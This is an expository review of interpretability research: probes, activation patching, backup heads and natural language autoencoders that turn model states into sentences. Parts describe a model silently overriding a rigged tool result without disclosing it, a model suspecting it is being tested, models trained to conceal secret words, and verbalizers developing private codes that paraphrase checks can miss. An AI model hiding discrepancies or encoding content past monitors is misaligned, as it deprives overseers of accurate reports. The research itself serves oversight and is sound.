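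Removing features that ranked high both for the probe and for influence on the answer reversed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe reversed 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%. Removing the probe-only features mostly changed the probe's output. The shared features had a larger effect partly because of how they were chosen, since one ranking measures influence on the answer. That can't be the full explanation, because removing the 16 features at the top of the influence ranking alone reversed only 5%.

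The probe did find something the model uses, because removing its entire direction reversed 18% of answers. Ranking features by alignment was misleading because it ignores how strongly each feature is active. For example, a hypothetical feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a strength of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's output, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a strength of 5 adds 1.5. Removing 16 features that Tiwari and colleagues chose using both factors reversed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 best-aligned features. These results come from one probe at one layer of one model.

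### A procedure for testing a readable word

Together, these experiments suggest a way to test whether a model uses something that a lens or probe finds.

1. Locate the word at every token and layer, and search for a wrong word of the same kind as a control. The reading may be only a trace of the prompt. In the small model Ouro-1.4B, Merin could identify a colour word from an irrelevant sentence at the last token almost perfectly, by comparing prompts that differed only in that word.
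2. Copy whole cells from a run with a different intermediate answer, one position and one layer at a time. This finds the handoff and shows the most that a smaller edit at the same place could be expected to achieve.
3. Swap only the part of the cell that represents the word, and compare the result with random edits of the same size. Record what the model says instead, since "California" and "Sacramento" point to different roles for the word.
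4. Look for other copies by editing several positions, or removing several components, at the same time.

Merin's arithmetic experiment is an example of the last step. Qwen2.5-7B had to compute b from two digits and then add b to a third number or subtract it, without writing b down. At the last token of the question, a probe could read b up to 58% of the time, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common value. Merin used pairs of problems with the same answer but different values of b, so that moving b from one problem to the other would change the answer.

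Replacing the states at all five tokens between b's equation and the token just before the answer digit, at every layer, produced that new answer in at most 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the digit that differed between the two equations produced it in about 90%. The model evidently used the digits again instead of carrying the value of b forward on its own. When the two problems had different answers, replacing the states at the five tokens produced the other problem's answer in 8% of pairs, so those tokens may carry a weak signal of some other kind.

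Other components can also hold copies. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads normally supply "Mary". Removing them reduced its lead over "John" by only 0.28 logits out of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing both groups together had 1.9 times the effect of removing each separately and adding the results. A backup head can look irrelevant while the main heads are in place, so Gong and colleagues find backups by measuring how much the effect of removing a head grows once the main heads are gone.

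Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such components are already active before an ablation, rather than switching on in response to it. They gradually weakened a signal in four models that judged statements true or false. Of 81 later components, 52 responded roughly linearly and in the opposite direction to the signal. These components had been counteracting the signal all along, and did so less as it weakened. Either way, an ablation can make the main component look less important than it is.

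### Why a failed edit doesn't prove that information is unused

Besides compensation, an edit can fail because it uses the wrong direction. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma lists of antonyms and of English words with French translations, and swapped the word in the question. Editing with either lens's direction worked in at most 7% of cases, while copying in the whole cell for the new word worked in 80% to 88%. The cell held information that the model used, but the lens directions didn't capture it. The Jacobian lens averages over many contexts, and it did worst on words with many meanings, such as "flat".

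An edit also has to be made at the right layer. Swapping "undue" for "rural" changed the answer from "due" to "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. Before layer 18, the lens couldn't read either word at its own token, and from layer 21, later tokens already had the information. An edit at the last token can also come too early if attention then brings the original information back in. An edit at one position may have little effect when the model combines evidence from many positions, as may have happened in Shan and colleagues' counting test.

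A failed edit is more informative when a similar edit is known to work. Merin recommends a positive control at the same distance from the answer and with a signal of similar strength. The last-token result in Gemma partly meets this standard, because the same swap worked at the city token and copying the whole last-token cell worked from layer 25. In the Dallas question, the swap also changed the output, though not to "Sacramento", so the edit wasn't simply too weak.

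The prompts given to Gemma were also unusually easy to search, because only two tokens could hold anything about the city. If a prompt mentioned Dallas thousands of tokens before asking for the capital, every token in between could hold a copy of "Texas", and editing them one at a time might miss the combined effect of several.

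## Translating an internal state into sentences: natural language autoencoders

A sentence could show who loves what, which the Jacobian lens's list of words can't. It could also contain a multiword name, a negation or a doubt. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method for getting such sentences from intermediate states. The Anthropic researchers trained one language model to describe a state and another to rebuild the state from the description alone.

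Researchers had already tried having a language model put a state into words. In 2024, Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced Patchscopes, which uses activation patching to read states instead of testing them. The researcher writes a separate prompt, such as a few names each followed by a short description, and ends it with a placeholder. They then replace the placeholder's state with the one under study, and the model continues the prompt by describing what that state represents. This method requires no training, but models describe states much better after being trained to do so.

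An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's states, using texts for which researchers know the answers. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the question determines what the oracle's answer covers. Even simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own oracles by up to 10%.

| Method | What its training rewards | What it produces from a state |
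|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | no training; averages the model's own Jacobians | a ranked list of tokens |
| Patchscopes | no training; uses the model as it is | a continuation of a chosen prompt |
| Activation oracle | right answers about known texts | an answer to a question |
| Natural language autoencoder | accurate rebuilding of the state | a free description |

### Training on the round trip

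The method uses three copies of a model. The target model stays fixed and supplies the internal states. The verbalizer describes these states in words, and the reconstructor turns the descriptions back into states.

1. The target model reads a text. The researchers take its state h at one token, usually about two thirds of the way through the layers, and rescale it to length one.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description. The state, multiplied by a constant, replaces the input vector of one token in that prompt. The verbalizer then writes a description z of four or five short passages.
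3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one under study, reads z and produces a rebuilt state ĥ.
4. The reward is −‖h − ĥ‖², so it is highest when the two states are identical. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they led to a better rebuilt state.

A plain copy of the target model writes nonsense at step 2, because it has never received a middle-layer state as input. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the features a language model would need to predict the next words. They trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on these lists before reinforcement learning, during which a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had learned. Without this initial training, the verbalizer's text became garbled in some early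 runs even as the reconstruction improved.

The researchers measure rebuilding by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average state. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing that average, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial supervised training and reached 0.6 to 0.8 with reinforcement learning.

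### What the descriptions recover

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on five tasks with known answers. In one, the text contains about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option, and the description should reveal whether the square marks right or wrong answers. Other tasks involve classifying the text and recognising how it continues. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Claude autoencoders scored about 78% to 86% on classification and 93% to 98% on continuations.

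Scores rose during training for all three models, but sometimes only slightly. For Opus 4.6, classification improved from 83% to 86%, so the verbalizer was already nearly as accurate after learning to imitate Claude's lists. The researchers used these scores to compare the autoencoders with one another and with their own earlier stages, not with other methods. They note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the scores aren't evidence that a description contains anything a reader of the text would miss.

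In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, an essay writer's native language or the period of a book, either from the text or from descriptions of four to eight of its own states. With almost all of 32 phrasings of the request, the model did better with the descriptions. Its states apparently held information that it couldn't report when asked directly. Given only the text, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen, so these tests leave less room for descriptions to improve on a stronger model's answers.

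All of Bazzani and Mossing's scores rose in the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, the rebuilding kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and at naming a plausible method behind a mathematical answer.

Lek and colleagues tested whether descriptions capture more than the topic. They paired texts that share most of their words but give different answers to the same question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge answered a question about one text, such as who lent the book, using the description of either that text or the other one in the pair. In three open models, the right description initially made the correct answer about two to three times as likely as the other description did. Within a few hundred training steps, this ratio rose to between three and eleven. The pairs covered 12 kinds of question, including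 simpler ones such as tense, so the ratio doesn't separately measure how well descriptions capture who did what to whom.

A verbalizer could also score well by guessing the words near the token. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) controls for this with models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word such as "moon" or "ship". At tokens where the models had received exactly the same text, the descriptions named the model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. The text can't explain that difference, so the descriptions must depend on the state.

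*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tests methods for reading internal states on incomplete sentences that a model can finish only by using an unstated concept, which gives each method a definite target. It applies its own two lenses and Oracle Lens, a method from Gurnee and colleagues that produces whole phrases, to the same state in Qwen3.6-27B. This avoids a common problem in comparing such methods, which is that each is applied to a different layer or model.

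### A tool result that the model ignored

In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' case studies, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and told it to use a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had given a different answer.

The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later went back to that answer instead of using the tool's result. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore think the model noticed the discrepancy at that point and hadn't planned to deceive.

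They checked this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output. Features for a number ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem, which confirms the early calculation. But the graph also showed that the model attended to both numbers when it answered, and more strongly to the one it had calculated. So the descriptions led to the right hypothesis about where 491 came from, but made the choice look simpler than it was. The verbalizer receives a state but no attention weights, so any account of what the model attended to is an inference from the state's contents.

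The researchers also tested whether editing a description changes what the model does. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, rebuilt a state from each version of the description, and added the difference between the two to the model's own state. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the model's state with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no such effect in Opus 4.6, though it worked in Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

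These edits show that some descriptions identify content that affects the output, but not that descriptions are a good guide to behaviour in general. Bazzani and Mossing report that Karvonen and colleagues used several methods, including this one, to predict whether changing a prompt would change a model's answer, and that none did better than reading the transcript alone.

### Invented details

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that one description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Invented details are often more closely related to the subject than this. For a passage on Korean historical records, a description named *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a plausible source that the passage didn't mention.

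Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model split the Opus 4.6 descriptions into claims and check them against the text. Zhang and Turner (2026) report in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* that 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% of claims about people and other entities and 24% of claims about details. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know which fact a model retrieved from a document, because claims about specifics such as a notice period or a treasurer's name are usually wrong.

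Lek and colleagues give an example in which the text states a performer's real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly identified the clause as being about a real name but contained the wrong names: "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". A ranked list of tokens might have shown only "name" and a few fragments. A fluent sentence about a name practically requires a name, and the verbalizer can always supply one because it is a full language model.

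The state may not contain the detail. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained probes on the states of Qwen2.5-7B and found that the probes recovered specific facts only about a third as well as the general subject. The initial supervised training may also encourage the verbalizer to add details it can't read from the state. The researchers invited Claude to include specific examples from the text, and a verbalizer that has learned this style will presumably keep writing specifics when it can read only the theme.

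Checking whether claims recur helps somewhat in spotting errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described each of the last ten tokens of a text separately, and claims that recurred were more often true. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a similar remedy for activation oracles, which samples several answers and keeps those that agree often enough. But samples from one reader can share a mistake. Anthropic advises reading descriptions for their themes and confirming findings by other methods. Even the themes can be useful. With these descriptions, an automated auditor found the hidden motive of a deliberately mistrained model in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% without them.

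### How a false description can rebuild a state

A description affects the reward only through the state ĥ that the reconstructor builds from it, so a true description and a false one earn the same reward if they produce the same ĥ. Suppose the verbalizer writes "silver" whenever a text is about gold. The reconstructor can learn to turn "silver" into the state for gold, and the pair will then get a perfect score with a false description every time. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a description can contain enough to identify a state without correctly explaining it.

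Zhang and Turner came close to building this case. They trained an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way, but for the supervised start they told Claude to make every statement about the text false. After reinforcement learning, the autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal start, even though 99.3% of its claims were wrong. Claude had still usually quoted the last token correctly, which may explain much of the score. When Zhang and Turner kept only the final passage of Claude's explanations, which deals with the last token, the FVE was 0.67.

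Even in the normal version, correct claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. Lek and colleagues also found that unsupported claims became more common as rebuilding improved, whereas in Anthropic's Claude autoencoders the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. The open models are smaller and the judges differed, so it isn't clear which trend is typical. In the four open-model autoencoders that Anthropic released, the text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims.

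Dingeto replaced single claims in the descriptions with false alternatives and measured whether the rebuilt state got worse. It got noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true figure is probably higher, because the test often missed information that the state was known to hold. Still, the rebuilt state stayed accurate when the descriptions were paraphrased and became much less accurate when Dingeto masked their content words, which suggests that the reconstruction score depends mostly on the general subject.

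In small artificial tasks, Dingeto also found private codes, such as "silver" for gold, in all five runs of standard training. A separately trained reconstructor made little use of the false words when it read the same descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording. The tests can't rule out a consistent false claim, because a French translation would turn "silver" into "argent" and keep the error.

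A description can also add true information without raising the reward. In an example from Lek and colleagues, a state is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that narrows this to left or right is informative, but the average of those two directions is zero, so the best single guess is no closer than before. Their alternative gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the state along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. In Gemma 3 12B, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61%, while the descriptions held about the same amount of useful information.

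Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims directly. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Adding the reward only for a short final phase made claims about the text substantially more accurate without much loss elsewhere.

### One description for one position

In a long document, the evidence for an answer may be spread over thousands of states, but each description covers only one. If the question comes after the document, descriptions of the document's tokens can't show which passage will matter. At the answer position, a state from too early a layer doesn't yet contain the facts that attention will bring in. It might hold only a pointer to them, like those Gur-Arieh and colleagues found, and a verbalizer might turn that pointer into a fluent but invented answer.

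Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every state in a single layer for a 100,000-token document would take about 50 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens of text.

Describing the states at only a sample of positions can miss important information. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The researchers described the states at 50 random tokens of each response, which ran to several thousand tokens, and found signs of suspicion less often in these descriptions than in the text itself. If 100 tokens in a text of 5,000 hold the relevant information, 50 random picks have a 64% chance of including at least one of them. With 100 such tokens in a text of 100,000, the chance is 5%. Better sampling wouldn't have solved the whole problem, because even the descriptions of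 states right next to the written suspicion showed no sign of it.

Averaging the states of many tokens reduces the computation needed but brings back dilution, since a fact held at one of 256 positions contributes only 1/256 of the average. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, as the averaged stretch grew, descriptions became steadily worse at revealing a secret word, which was readable mainly at the start of the model's reply. They became better at revealing that the model had made something up, until the stretch grew longer than the invented passage. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) averaged states over whole documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens and split the result into features. In its examples, this identified general themes more reliably than adding up the features of individual tokens. An average may therefore reveal that a document is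 a lease, but it is unlikely to reveal the notice period.

Bazzani and Mossing also trained a small attention layer to give the verbalizer a summary of all earlier states. This helped it date books but made little difference on the other tests. The training texts were at most 300 tokens long. In another version, the verbalizer received the states of 12 consecutive tokens, and its descriptions contained a run of tokens copied from the text that averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 in the basic version. A reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, so the verbalizer can get much of the reward by copying.

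Activation oracles can read even more positions; *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) gives its oracle one state for every token of the text. But the oracle is itself a transformer, so its own attention can combine facts from different positions. If it says that Yuki has been to Paris, it may have connected the name and the landmark itself, even if the model under study never did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer given a single state has less opportunity for such inferences, so although this restriction leaves out most of a long document, it also makes it easier to attribute a description's contents to the model under study.
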